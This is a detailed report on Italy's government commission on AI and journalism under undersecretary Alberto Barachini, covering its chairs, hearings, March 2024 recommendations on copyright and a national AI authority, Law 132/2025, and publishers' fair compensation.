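# Alberto Barachini and Italy's government commission on AI and information

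## Who Barachini is, and how the commission was set up and changed its chair

Alberto Barachini is an Italian journalist and senator who has been undersecretary for information and publishing in Giorgia Meloni's government since the autumn of 2022. In October 2023 the Department for Information and Publishing (the Department), which he directs, set up a panel of experts to advise the government on how artificial intelligence affects journalism and news publishers. The panel's official name is Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione, and the press nicknamed it the "algorithms commission". Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, chaired it for about ten weeks. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology, took over on 5 January 2024.

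The commission grew out of worries about money and trust. Technology companies train chatbots on newspaper articles, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never open the newspaper's site. The same software also produces text, pictures and voices that readers cannot easily tell from a journalist's work. The commission could hear witnesses on these matters and write a report, but it could not make rules. Much of the early argument about it, including over who should chair it, was about how much that limit mattered.

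### Barachini's career and his office

Barachini came to politics from television news. His biography on the website of the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri) starts his career in 1994 at *Il Tirreno*, a Tuscan daily. In 1999 he moved to Mediaset, the commercial broadcasting group founded by Silvio Berlusconi. He presented the TG4 news, reported from countries including Iraq, Albania and the United States, and became central chief editor of Tgcom24, the group's all-news channel. In 2018 he entered the Senate for Forza Italia, the party Berlusconi also founded. From July 2018 to October 2022 he chaired the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster. The cabinet named him undersecretary on 31 October 2022, and he took the oath two days later. He still held the post on 26 November 2026, when he opened a conference on digital change at the news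 agency Adnkronos (Zazoom, *Intervento Alberto Barachini Adnkronos Q&A*, 2026).

The Department has influence mainly because it handles public support for publishers and the state's contracts with news agencies, and can attach conditions to that money. Under a reform that the Department introduced, an agency qualifies for a state contract only if it employs journalists permanently and pays them at least the minimum in the national collective agreement. Agencies that hire more journalists get more valuable contracts. The commission presented this reform as a model for AI policy in its *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, the report that Benanti signed on 25 March 2024. The Department created the commission, so this praise is weak evidence by itself, but the journalists' union had said much the same at its hearing.

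Digital policy is the responsibility of Alessio Butti, another undersecretary in the prime minister's office and a senator of Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party. According to a decree that the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) issued on 6 May 2026, the prime minister delegated technological innovation, the digital agenda, the country's digital transformation and, expressly, artificial intelligence to Butti on 25 November 2022. Barachini could therefore act on AI only through press policy.

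Razzante (2024), in *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, interprets this division as a tacit bargain between the coalition parties, in which Brothers of Italy wanted AI for itself and Forza Italia wanted the final say over television, partly because of Mediaset's interests. The article is an opinion piece and cites no document or witness for the bargain. The formal split of powers is consistent with such a bargain, but also with an ordinary division of posts among allies.

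As early as March 2023, Barachini complained that online competitors drew advertising away from traditional media while escaping national laws, according to Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Barachini, governo supporta Ue su pluralismo e libertà dei media* (2023). He named AI as one of the new areas to regulate and said people were only beginning to grasp the extent of its impact. He also warned that European media rules were becoming so intricate that lawmakers had to watch for overlaps and contradictions, a complaint similar to one critics made about his own commission within a year.

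Four other bodies appear in this report, and none of them answers to Barachini. FIEG is the federation of Italian newspaper publishers, FNSI is the journalists' union, and the Order of Journalists is the professional body that registers journalists. AGCOM is Italy's independent communications regulator, which parliament created by a 1997 law.

The commission began work while the European Union's AI Act was still being negotiated and before Italy had a text for its own AI law. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets common rules on artificial intelligence for the whole Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and took effect in stages after that. Italy's law, Law 132/2025 of 23 September 2025, started as a bill that the cabinet approved on 23 April 2024.

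### The remit and the members

The Department created and housed the commission, which reported to the government. According to *AI and media*, a notice from Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the law firm of one of the members, the commission was to start on 24 October 2023, hear the main interested parties, and draft a report for the government. It held its first hearing, with FIEG, on 7 November.

Barachini, quoted by L'Indipendente in *La Commissione Algoritmi*, described two tasks for the commission. The first was to defend copyright, on which it would make observations that could become the basis of a legislative proposal. The second was to defend original journalistic work and editorial responsibility, the principle that somebody answers for what a newspaper prints. Benanti later described the commission's work more neutrally in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, as mainly a study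 of the effects that AI could have on the industry. Barachini's description puts the commission on the side of authors and publishers, which Benanti's does not.

The commission had ten members, nearly all from universities. Amato specialised in constitutional law, Benanti in moral theology and the ethics of technology, and Giusella Finocchiaro, a professor and practising lawyer, in digital law. According to nss magazine's *We need young people, not old people, to regulate AI*, none of the members was under forty, and none was an entrepreneur with direct market experience.

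### The case for and against Amato

Amato, born in 1938, had twice been prime minister. He had also run the treasury, the interior ministry and the competition authority, and served on the Constitutional Court, including as its president. None of these jobs had to do with computers, and his appointment quickly drew jokes in October 2023. One post imagined his first day on the algorithms commission, and nss magazine asked readers whether they had ever tried to explain an app to their grandfather. Abroad, Boing Boing's *Italy appoints 85-year-old with no AI knowledge to head AI commission* (2023) acknowledged that objecting to his age was unfair, but questioned whether Italy had nobody better suited than a man with no background in AI or information technology. It also attributed the choice to Meloni.

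Davide Carboni, a company founder who teaches at LUISS university in Rome, made a more serious criticism. He took Amato's appointment as proof that the government "sees only the risks and not the opportunities" and meant to slow innovation down to protect what existed. Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister and leader of the League, told the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that he shared Meloni's misgivings and found it curious to put a constitutional lawyer in charge of artificial intelligence. So Meloni's unease about Amato was public in October, well before the quarrel that ended his time as chair.

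nss magazine, for all its mockery, also supplied a partial defence. The chair of such a body is a master of ceremonies, it argued. Amato would set the agenda while the experts led the hearings, and his name would reassure professions that were nervous about AI. At most, the magazine guessed, the commission would write up its hearings and ask for a new watchdog. (The 2024 report did ask for a national AI authority, along with a good deal else.)

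Barachini's own account of the commission's tasks supports a better defence. Whether a company may train software on a newspaper's archive, and who is responsible for an article that no person wrote, are primarily legal questions, so a former president of the Constitutional Court is a reasonable person to ask. The commission needed technical knowledge among its members, but the chair didn't necessarily have to provide it. On that view, the make-up of the whole panel deserved more scrutiny than the chair's age, and the lack of an entrepreneur is the stronger complaint. An expert who had built or sold these systems could have told the jurists which of their ideas were workable.

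Carboni's criticism is harder to answer, because Barachini had framed the work as a defence of something. But that was a choice about the remit, which a younger chair would have inherited.

### From Amato to Benanti

Amato left over a quarrel about Constitutional Court judges, not AI. Parliament elects some of the Court's judges by a three-fifths majority, a threshold meant to force parties to agree on a candidate. On 1 January 2024, *La Repubblica* published an interview in which Amato, speaking about the Court, warned that Italian democracy was at risk and that the country could follow Poland and Hungary.

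Amato explained his reasoning at more length later that year. He said that courts protect the rights of people whom populist majorities dislike, such as migrants, homosexuals and prisoners, and that a majority may come to resent a body that can block its decisions. The governments of Hungary under Viktor Orbán, and of Poland before Donald Tusk returned to office, had responded by bringing their constitutional courts under executive control. He added that Italy was far from this.

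Meloni replied on 4 January at her New Year press conference. According to the journalist Simonetta Fiori, she said that Amato wanted only judges from the left, whereas it was now the right's turn. She also disowned his appointment, and L'Indipendente quotes her as saying "I think it is known" that it "is not my initiative". This was very probably true in the narrow sense, since the commission belonged to Barachini's Department and he belongs to a different party from hers. But the Department is part of the prime minister's office, so Meloni was telling the public that she had not wanted the man who chaired one of her own office's commissions.

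Amato resigned the next day and explained why to the *Corriere della Sera*. Agasso (2024), in *La Stampa*, quotes the start of his explanation, which was that the body was a commission of the prime minister's office. The *Corriere*'s headline also included his complaint that Meloni had not understood what he said about the Court. L'Indipendente concluded that he resigned because of her criticism and that technical matters had little to do with it.

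Father Benanti was named as the new chair within hours. ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) had reported the appointment by 17:28 that afternoon, with a statement from Barachini. Barachini said he had come to know Benanti's "competence and balance" over the months of work, and that he hoped soon to have a first report to present to Meloni and Butti.

Amato discussed the episode again nine months later in an interview with Fiori (2024), *Non si può lottizzare la Corte costituzionale. Serve condivisione*. The government had just tried and failed to elect Meloni's legal adviser, Francesco Saverio Marini, to the Constitutional Court without seeking the opposition's agreement. Fiori suggested that Meloni's words in January had in effect forced Amato to resign. Amato called those words *un infortunio*, a mishap or blunder, and went back to discussing the Court, without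 saying that the commission had suffered from the change or that he missed it. He said he had no objection to a judge who came from the right, so long as the judge did not treat the party that had put him forward as a shareholder he had to answer to.

Benanti was a practical choice because he had sat on the commission from the beginning and knew what the witnesses had said. He is a friar of the Third Order Regular of Saint Francis and teaches moral theology, bioethics and digital ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He advised Pope Francis on AI. In October 2023 the secretary-general of the United Nations had appointed him to an advisory body on how the world should govern AI, where he was the only Italian among just under forty experts. In 2018, according to Anagnia, Italy's ministry of economic development had also picked him for a group of thirty experts who were to draw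 up national strategies on AI and on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.

Some people joked about the friar as readily as they had about the old man, but the friar's expertise was harder to mock. In a statement published by the Pontifical Gregorian University, he said that a machine could now tell stories and shape public opinion, and that journalism needed "ethical guard rails" to preserve space for democratic discussion. This is recognisably the second of Barachini's two tasks, expressed in an ethicist's language.

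### No powers, and a second committee

L'Indipendente thought the dispute over the chair had distracted attention from the more basic question of what the commission was for. It described the body as a think tank with a clear purpose but unclear methods and effects. The government was not obliged to take the experts' advice. Ministers might find it too restrictive for economic growth, or it might come to nothing because of the rivalry between Brothers of Italy and Forza Italia before the European elections of June 2024.

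Butti also had his own committee, which dated from a prime ministerial decree of 13 October 2023, less than two weeks before Barachini's commission first met. Its job was to help write Italy's national AI strategy. According to AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a notice from the state's digital agency, it had thirteen members under Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist who headed the Italian association for artificial intelligence. They included Benanti, engineers, an astrophysicist, a professor of marketing, a constitutional lawyer and the president of the national research council.

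L'Indipendente argued that if Benanti aligned the two groups, one of them was redundant, and that if he did not, he would be a servant of two masters, like the hero of Goldoni's comedy.

The critics were right about the commission's powers, and Benanti agreed. On 18 January 2024 he appeared before the RAI oversight committee, which Barachini used to chair, and members of parliament questioned him about the commission's role (Commissione parlamentare di vigilanza Rai, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). Giorgio Maria Bergesio, a senator of the League, asked whether it would move towards running things or only give general guidance for others to carry out, and how it would deal with AGCOM. Maria Elena Boschi, of the centrist party Italia Viva, asked whether it would propose legislation.

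Benanti answered that the commission had a very narrow field and that its draft aimed only to offer politicians a scenario, with the possibilities and limits its members could see. The report would probably separate what Italy could already do with existing tools from what would need new law. He gave no answer about AGCOM. That was a gap, because AGCOM is a regulator with its own statute and powers over the media, and an advisory body that hopes its ideas will be applied needs to know who would apply them.

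The charge of overlap is weaker than L'Indipendente made it. A national strategy covers health, industry, schools and public offices, and news is a small part of it. Few of Butti's experts had any obvious reason to spend time on newspaper copyright. The two offices did collide over legislation, since any AI bill would have to cover copyright, and Barachini's Department and Butti's both had a claim to that subject. Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, a 2024 interview with Benanti, mentions discussions between the two departments over the government's bill, particularly on copyright. Benanti's seat on both bodies evidently did not settle the matter in advance, so the first half of the dilemma fails.

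Benanti did not accept that he had masters to serve. Asked how he managed to belong to so many committees, he laughed and compared himself to a spinning top, which falls over if it stops. His serious answer was that such work is "prepolitical". He said both committees had analysed what was going on and judged it with scientific competence, then left the decisions to politicians, "as is right". His position is coherent. It fully concedes the point about powers, and it makes the commission's worth depend on whether anybody used its work.

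Barachini's reply, so far as he gave one, was that the government had. On the day of Benanti's appointment, he had promised that the first report would go to Butti as well as Meloni, so the two undersecretaries would at least read the same text. In October 2024, in a video on Dailymotion, he went further and said that the commission's substantial report had been taken up in the AI bill then before the Senate. He listed copyright protection, transparency about AI-made content, and a new crime of spreading deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people or events. As an undersecretary, he has an obvious interest in making this claim, and it needs checking article by article against the law that parliament passed.

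The division of labour between the two offices has since become more firmly set in Butti's favour. Article 19 of Law 132/2025 assigns the national AI strategy to the part of the prime minister's office that deals with innovation and digital transition, which must reach agreement with the national AI authorities and consult the ministers for industry, universities and defence. Barachini's Department has no part in this. The decree of May 2026 set up a new committee of thirteen, again under Greco, to revise the strategy. Its members work without pay and under official secrecy until 31 January 2027 at the latest. Benanti is also a member. In the same month, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (2026) set up the regulator's own working group on pluralism and copyright on digital platforms that use AI.

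## What the commission heard and what it recommended

The commission held hearings during its first three months, from November 2023 to January 2024. It heard FIEG first, then FNSI, the Order of Journalists, Google, Meta Platforms, a journalist named Fontanarosa and, last, Microsoft. Amato chaired the hearings in November and December, and Benanti took over in January. The main source for the hearings is the 2024 report, in which the commission attributed some positions to named witnesses and others only to "some" of those it had heard.

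### What the witnesses wanted

FIEG worried mainly about losing traffic. Readers who follow a search engine's link see the advertising on the newspaper's site, but a chatbot's answer takes those visits away. FIEG also complained that chatbots tend to repeat portions of articles, producing what it called "pervasive" copies of protected work. Still, it saw opportunities for publishers in AI and told the commission that the industry had begun work on its own codes of conduct.

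The journalists' union FNSI was worried about jobs, particularly those of journalists who mostly compile material from other sources, who it said make up a significant share of the profession. Elsewhere in the 2024 report, the commission listed the automation of repetitive work as a benefit of AI because it would free journalists to investigate. That is largely the same work these journalists do. Publishers could use the time saved to do more reporting or to employ fewer people, and the commission didn't say what would make them choose more reporting.

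Publishers and journalists agreed that AI-made content should carry a label. The developers described joint work on a common way to identify artificial photos and videos, and stressed that their systems need good training material, such as professional journalism. Google pointed to a control it had offered since September 2023, which lets a publisher keep its site out of the data for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The commission did not attribute any position by name to the Order of Journalists, Fontanarosa, Meta or Microsoft.

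The list of witnesses does not include AGCOM, the regulator that already dealt with the media and online platforms. It also does not include RAI, any commercial broadcaster, any group representing readers, or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, although the commission cited OpenAI's public remarks. Turrini (2024), an Italian lawyer and journalist, objected that the commission had consulted large organisations and left out the small and medium-sized firms that make up much of the Italian economy. That is a fair complaint, but AGCOM's absence probably mattered more, because the commission went on to recommend a new authority for AI without hearing from the existing regulator.

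The commission received technical help from the Blockchain & Web3 Observatory at the Politecnico di Milano, a university. The commission then recommended blockchain, the observatory's speciality, as one of the technologies for marking news.

### Benanti before the RAI oversight committee

The commission was drafting its report by 18 January 2024, when Benanti told the Commissione parlamentare di vigilanza Rai that three themes were emerging. The first was journalists, who might become secondary in producing news, to the point where a newsroom could have no journalists. The second was the publishing industry, since journalists need solvent employers. The third was technology companies, which select and distribute news without having the legal status of publishers.

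He called the platforms the "elephant in the room" and said courts had been timid about treating them as publishers. He traced their protection to an American law that freed online companies from liability so that a young market could attract investment. He argued that this made sense when there were many small firms, but that nine global companies worth more than a trillion dollars now ran AI and innovation. As an ethicist, he said, he did not know which legal instrument could change this.

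The commission asked platforms only for effective policies against manipulated content around elections, and did not propose treating them as publishers. It gave a good legal reason for this caution in the appendix to its report. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 regulation on online services, member states are not to add national requirements on matters the act covers. The largest problem Benanti described to parliament was therefore the one an Italian advisory body could do least about.

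Maurizio Lupi, of the centre-right group Noi Moderati, asked where education ends and regulation begins. Benanti answered that training was the fundamental issue. He recalled the television teacher who once taught Italians their own language, and suggested that RAI could do something similar for AI, including programmes for schools that lack their own expertise. The commission later recommended training for journalists, but its report contains no proposal for RAI.

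### The report of March 2024

The 2024 report runs to thirty pages, nearly half of them an appendix. The Politecnico's observatory gave the document a time stamp, so that anyone could tell it from later versions. Benanti had expected to separate measures that needed new law from the rest, but the commission arranged the finished text by subject. Its concerns and main proposals were these:

- **Copyright:** a legal duty on AI developers to keep a register of the protected news content they train on, model licences, and a standard wording for opt-outs.
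- **Authenticity:** marking of editorial content, so that readers can trace where it came from.
- **Disinformation:** a request to platforms for policies against manipulated text, audio and video before elections.
- **Publishers' income:** monitoring of fair compensation, and attention to competition for advertising.
- **Jobs and the profession:** "human value" as the guiding criterion, and training in digital skills.
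- **Governance:** a national authority or agency for AI.

The commission named competition among its strategic areas, but it proposed no specific measure on advertising, or even that the competition authority investigate. FIEG feared losing traffic, and some witnesses foresaw unfair competition from companies that fill their pages mostly with AI-made text and sell advertising against it. The commission added that news aggregators, which repackage other people's articles, had already done damage. They give readers free news and collect personal data to target advertising.

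### "Human value", jobs and training

On jobs, the commission proposed a principle it called *valore uomo*, or "human value". Institutions and companies would base every strategic decision about AI on it. A publisher would treat its journalists as an asset and give them up-to-date tools, instead of looking for ways to do without them.

The principle as stated commits nobody to anything. The commission's example, the Department's reform of news agency contracts, is much more concrete. A contract's value rises with the number of journalists, so an agency that replaces staff with software loses some of its public income. If it loses more than it saves in wages, it is better off financially keeping the journalists. The Department doesn't need to define AI or inspect how a newsroom uses it for this to work.

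However, the scheme only influences companies that depend on public money. A newspaper funded by subscriptions and advertising has no public contract to lose. The scheme also rewards the number of journalists, with little regard for the quality of their work.

The appendix to the 2024 report records a hope that public support for publishing would depend on rules about AI in newsrooms, with specific attention to protecting jobs. This was probably the most practical suggestion in the report, because the Department handles that support and Barachini would not have needed Butti's agreement on AI policy to pursue it. But the commission left it in the appendix and did not work out what the rules should be.

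The commission recommended continuous courses in digital skills for journalists, leading to certificates. The courses would teach what can and cannot be concluded from an AI system's output, which might also reduce the effect of its biases. The commission also proposed industrial doctorates, with students working inside publishing companies, and partnerships between publishers, technology firms and university laboratories. It also wanted a regulatory sandbox, which is normally a scheme that lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Under the commission's proposal, the regulator would also fund pilot projects and prototypes of AI applications.

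The commission also hoped that voluntary codes would spread. It cited research published in September 2023 on the AI policies of 52 news organisations worldwide. About 69 per cent of the policies mentioned AI's pitfalls, such as invented facts, but only 8 per cent specified how anyone would be held to account, which is a reason to doubt how much codes can do. Adoption is harder because Italy has just under 10,000 communication companies, and the commission also wanted consultancies, freelancers and public relations people to adopt similar guidelines.

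Later government policy emphasized training, but mostly for people other than journalists. *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia della strategia* (Bosco, 2026) describes universities, research and training as central to the draft decree that adapts Italian law to the AI Act. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees on AI in June 2026. *Il Cdm approva la normativa sull'IA. Ecco cosa prevede* (Santucci, 2026) reports that AI enters the curriculum of the *licei*, Italy's academic secondary schools, and that the education ministry set aside 300 million euros for its initiatives. Law 132/2025 is closer to the commission's advice because it provides for AI courses run by professional orders, which include the Order of Journalists.

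The labour minister, Marina Calderone, also promised that no automated system would decide on hiring, dismissals or disciplinary measures. That promise would not stop an employer from replacing journalists with software, which was FNSI's concern.

### The authority the commission asked for

The commission insisted most on governance, arguing that none of its proposals could work without a national AI authority or agency to act as a strategic centre. The AI Act, then close to adoption, would require each member state to have at least a notifying authority, to approve and monitor the organisations that check whether AI systems meet the rules, and a market surveillance authority, to supervise the systems themselves.

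The commission "strongly" suggested that Italy should not wait to set up its own AI body. Spain had already set up its agency, and the European Commission had created its AI Office in January 2024, before the regulation became law. The Italian body would need solid expertise in the "hard sciences" to understand how the technology works and keep up with it. It would also coordinate every other public body whose work involves AI, and help publishers adopt the technology by promoting guidelines and good practice.

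Turrini pointed out that the AI Act already provided for such an authority, and she thought the report as a whole added nothing to what people already knew or to existing and forthcoming law. She is largely right about the authority, since the commission contributed only the timing and the description of the staff. But her verdict on the whole report is too harsh, because the AI Act did not tie public money to the number of journalists, and the proposed register went further than the summary of training content that the Act requires.

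The commission wanted Italy to name its authorities under the AI Act before the deadline of 2 August 2025. The government's bill of April 2024 identified them within a month of the commission's report, but parliament did not pass it until September 2025, about seven weeks after the deadline.

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 gives responsibility for AI to two existing agencies. AgID, the state's digital agency, promotes innovation and acts as the notifying authority. ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, supervises AI systems and can inspect and impose penalties. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance, Consob and Ivass, still supervise their own fields. AgID and ACN must also run sandboxes together, which the AI Act already requires. The Italian law does not reserve any sandboxes for publishing.

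Italy's arrangement partly matches the commission's advice. Both agencies are technical bodies, which fits the request for scientific expertise, and the commission had never insisted on a new institution. But it had asked for one point of reference, and Italy has two. A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates them. Its members are the two agencies' directors and the head of the digital transformation department, which is in Butti's portfolio. Neither agency specialises in the press, and a publisher looking for the guidance the commission had in mind has no obvious place to go.

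AGCOM would have been the natural candidate for that part of the work. Its president, Giacomo Lasorella, described its role to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies on 6 May 2025, while the bill was before them. According to AssoSoftware's *Audizione Lasorella Comm. riunite Trasporti e Attivita produttive 06.05* (2025), a trade association's summary, he told deputies that AGCOM coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act in Italy. He called the Digital Services Act and the AI Act complementary, because the first deals with services and the second with the architecture of AI. He also pointed to article 50 of the AI Act, which requires clear disclosure of certain AI-made content.

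Lasorella's argument is persuasive for news. A fabricated report on a social network raises questions about both the platform and the AI system, and readers gain little if separate offices handle the two. Parliament left AGCOM's powers over digital services intact but did not make it an AI authority. Santucci listed AgID, ACN, the Bank of Italy, Consob, Ivass and the privacy regulator, but not AGCOM, as the bodies responsible under the June 2026 drafts. Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, which adapts Italian law to the AI Act, entered into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*.

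### Did the report shape the law?

Barachini again credited the commission, as he had in the Dailymotion video, and thanked it when the Senate gave the bill its final approval in September 2025. It is plausible that the commission had some influence on the bill, since the cabinet approved it 29 days after Benanti signed the report.

The bill's contents are weaker evidence of the commission's influence. European law already required Italy to name AI authorities and to apply rules on disclosing AI-made content, and the opt-out from text and data mining dates from a 2019 directive. The bill would probably have dealt with these subjects if the commission had never met. The commission had not recommended any new criminal offence, including the deepfake crime on Barachini's list. The register of training content, its most distinctive legal proposal, is not in Law 132/2025. The report may well have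 strengthened Barachini's position in discussions with Butti's office, which would be a real effect for an advisory body, but it is hard to identify an article of the law that exists because of the report.

In remarks published by ASviS, an Italian alliance for sustainable development, Benanti called the document a first, interim report that the commission had handed to the prime minister's office. There is no public sign of a second report, or of any meeting of the commission in 2025 or 2026. Benanti has continued to advise the government on Butti's side, in the new strategy committee. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* reported on 18 June 2026 that the committee had begun work with Butti present. Its members include officials from the ministries of industry, universities and defence, but nobody is listed as representing Barachini's Department or a news publisher.

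## Getting publishers paid when AI uses their content

Suppose an Italian newspaper publishes an investigation into a hospital's contracts on its website. A technology company copies it, along with millions of other pages, to train a language model. Months later, somebody asks a chatbot about the hospital and gets an answer that draws on the investigation, without visiting the newspaper's site. The publisher has some legal right at each stage, but these rights become harder to use with each step from publication to the chatbot's answer.

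### The article goes online

Copyright protects the article's wording as soon as the journalist has written it, but not the facts. A rival paper may therefore report the same contracts in its own words, and in principle an AI system may too.

Since 2021 Italian publishers have also had a separate right over how online services use their journalism. Article 43-bis of the copyright law, which implements article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, lets publishers permit or forbid such use and requires online services to pay "fair compensation" for using press articles. Links are exempt, as are "very short extracts", which Italian law defines as portions that do not spare the reader the need to consult the whole article. This definition matters for AI because a good summary often does spare the reader that need.

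### The copy made for training

To train a model, a developer selects texts, converts them to a usable format and runs software that extracts data from them. This involves copying protected works, which normally requires permission. The text and data mining exception removes that requirement in many cases. Non-profit researchers may mine works to which they have lawful access. Anyone else, including a commercial developer, may do the same unless the rights holder has reserved the works. This reservation is called the opt-out, and the directive's example of how to express it for material on the open web is by machine-readable means.

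The commission described a negotiated payment as one of the exception's conditions, but the directive contains no such condition for commercial mining. If the newspaper doesn't opt out, the company may train on the investigation without paying. So the publisher's bargaining power at this stage comes almost entirely from its ability to refuse.

By the time the commission wrote its report, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC had blocked the software that collects pages for ChatGPT, while the Associated Press had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI. But blocking does little about a model that has already been trained, and it doesn't cover copies of a newspaper's articles on other sites.

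Enforcement is even harder. The publisher has to show in civil court that the company copied its work unlawfully. The company can reply that the exception covered the copying, and only the company knows what it used. The commission regarded this gap in technical knowledge and information as the main obstacle to protecting copyright, and designed its most ambitious proposal to close it.

### The register, opt-outs and licences

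The commission wanted a national law requiring developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they use for training. The AI Act requires only a public summary. According to the draft that the commission quoted, this summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and a developer could comply by listing its main data collections and describing the rest. The newspaper might learn from such a summary that a model had used a huge collection of web pages, but a register could show whether the hospital investigation was among them.

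The commission accepted that the duty to keep a register would have to allow for technical limits, with a manageable interval between updates as publishers signed licences or withdrew their work. It did not specify who could consult the register or what would happen to a company that kept a false one. It also wanted the duty to cover "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system professionally. A newspaper that drafts headlines with a chatbot is a deployer, but it has no way of knowing what the chatbot's maker trained on. The commission said this part needed to be weighed against international competitiveness.

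The commission proposed a standard opt-out phrase modelled on *riproduzione riservata* ("all rights reserved"), which Italian papers print under their articles. Using the same phrase everywhere would make publishers' wishes clear to every developer. It would also need a machine-readable version, since crawlers collect pages without a person reading them. The AI Act supports opt-outs by requiring makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting them. A recital to the act extends this requirement to any model sold in the Union, wherever it was trained.

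The commission wanted to protect each publisher's choice about whether to opt out, and so encourage a market in licences. It said it did not want a mass opt-out, which it thought would significantly harm the quality of AI models. OpenAI had publicly argued that good models need copyrighted material, and some of the witnesses had made the same point.

The developers' argument is probably true, but it is an argument for access, which they can pay for, just as a steel mill pays for iron ore. The commission's position also has some tension, because a company has little reason to pay for articles it can take for free. A licensing market needs many publishers to opt out first, or at least threaten to.

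The commission also suggested model contracts and collective licences, which would help small publishers most. An AI company can easily do without one local paper because it has thousands of others to train on, but it would lose much more if a group that licensed most of the Italian press withheld its content.

In an appendix, the commission mentioned stronger measures that legislators sometimes use when one side is much weaker. They can presume certain facts in the weaker party's favour, shift the burden of proof to the other side, or impose compulsory licences. The commission recommended none of these for AI. This was arguably a missed opportunity, since a presumption that a developer had copied a publisher's public articles would help the publisher even if the developer kept poor records.

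### Fair compensation and its formula

A publisher seeking fair compensation doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, because it is negotiating a price for a use it permits. If the talks fail, either side can ask AGCOM to determine the amount. The figure gives them a benchmark, but it does not bind them (Di Giorgi, *Meta v. AGCOM*, 2026), and they can still go to court.

AGCOM set out its method in Resolution 3/23/CONS of January 2023. It takes the advertising revenue a platform earns from using a publisher's articles and subtracts the revenue the publisher earns from readers the platform sends to the publisher's site. The publisher can receive up to 70 per cent of the difference. Its share depends on criteria such as how often people view its articles, its online audience, how many journalists it employs and what both sides spend on technology.

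The figures below are invented. They compare a year when a platform mostly shows links with a year when it mostly answers questions itself.

| Invented example, in euros | Mostly links | Mostly AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's advertising revenue from the paper's articles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Paper's revenue from readers the platform sends | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Difference | 600,000 | 900,000 |
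| Maximum compensation (70 per cent) | 420,000 | 630,000 |
| Paper's total income from the platform | 820,000 | 730,000 |

The formula rightly makes the platform owe more when it sends fewer readers. In the example, the paper loses 300,000 euros of income from visits and can recover 210,000 of it. But even at the 70 per cent ceiling, the publisher bears almost a third of the loss, and the calculation assumes that the platform's advertising revenue stays the same.

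The first line of the table is the problem for chatbots, because a model that answers from what it learned in training blends countless texts, and nobody can say how much of a sentence about the hospital came from one investigation. The commission thought that fair compensation might apply to AI, but warned that someone would first have to trace answers to particular articles automatically and in real time. A chatbot funded only by subscriptions has no advertising revenue, so there is nothing to share under AGCOM's method.

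The prospects are better for systems that look up documents before they write, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The developer can record which articles the system retrieved and show them to the user. The commission mentioned this technique as initial support for its separate proposal that AI systems identify the sources behind their answers. Publishers and AI developers could count the articles listed as sources, though the list wouldn't settle how much each one contributed.

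### Meta's challenge to the Italian system

Meta, the owner of Facebook, asked the regional administrative court for Lazio to annul AGCOM's 2023 decision. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Italian rules were compatible with European law. The commission warned in its report that the value of fair compensation depended on the answer.

On 12 May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may give publishers a right to fair payment as long as the payment is in return for permission to use their articles, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026). Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or to grant it without charge, and a platform that doesn't use their articles owes nothing.

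Subject to the Lazio court's checks, the judges also accepted the duties that Italy imposes on platforms during negotiations. A platform must hand over the data needed to calculate the payment, because only the platform knows what the articles earn it. It must not make a publisher's work less visible in search results, since it could otherwise frighten the publisher into accepting a low offer. AGCOM can fine companies up to 1 per cent of their annual turnover for breaches.

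Di Giorgi, who works at AGCOM, presents the ruling as an important endorsement of the Italian model. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*, is more cautious, and her reading is closer to the text. The Lazio court still has to decide whether the Italian law can be interpreted to meet the conditions. Rosati also points out that it is unsettled what counts as use. Articles often appear on social networks because members post them, and it isn't obvious that the network is then using them. An AI company would find it harder to argue that it isn't using an article, because its own software selects and summarises it.

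Rosati also argues that proposals to let developers train AI without consent in return for a fee have no legal basis, because states may not turn an exclusive right into a mere claim to payment. Her argument would rule out at least some versions of the compulsory licence in the commission's appendix. It does not affect the existing text and data mining exception, so publishers who want developers to ask for consent still have to opt out.

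### What Law 132/2025 changed

Law 132/2025 entered into force on 10 October 2025 (Sandonnini, 2025, *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025*). Article 25 changed copyright law to protect works created with the help of AI, provided they result from the author's own intellectual work. It also allows AI systems to extract text and data from online works under Italy's existing text and data mining rules. Article 26 makes it an offence to extract text or data in breach of those rules.

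The law gives publishers some clarity. Developers can no longer dispute whether Italy's text and data mining rules cover generative AI, and a company that ignores an opt-out risks criminal as well as civil liability. The criminal risk is small for a large company, since the basic penalty under the article that parliament amended is a fine of 51 to 2,065 euros. Publishers still have to find out that their articles were in the training data, and without the register they have no new way to do so. The law also sets no standard opt-out wording and creates no collective licences.

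In his 2024 interview, Benanti does not say what Barachini's and Butti's departments each wanted in their discussions over copyright. But the outcome places almost no new burden on developers, which is much closer to what an office concerned with innovation would choose than to the commission's programme. European law may also have influenced it. The AI Act harmonises transparency rules across the EU, and a company could have challenged an Italian register as an unlawful addition to them.

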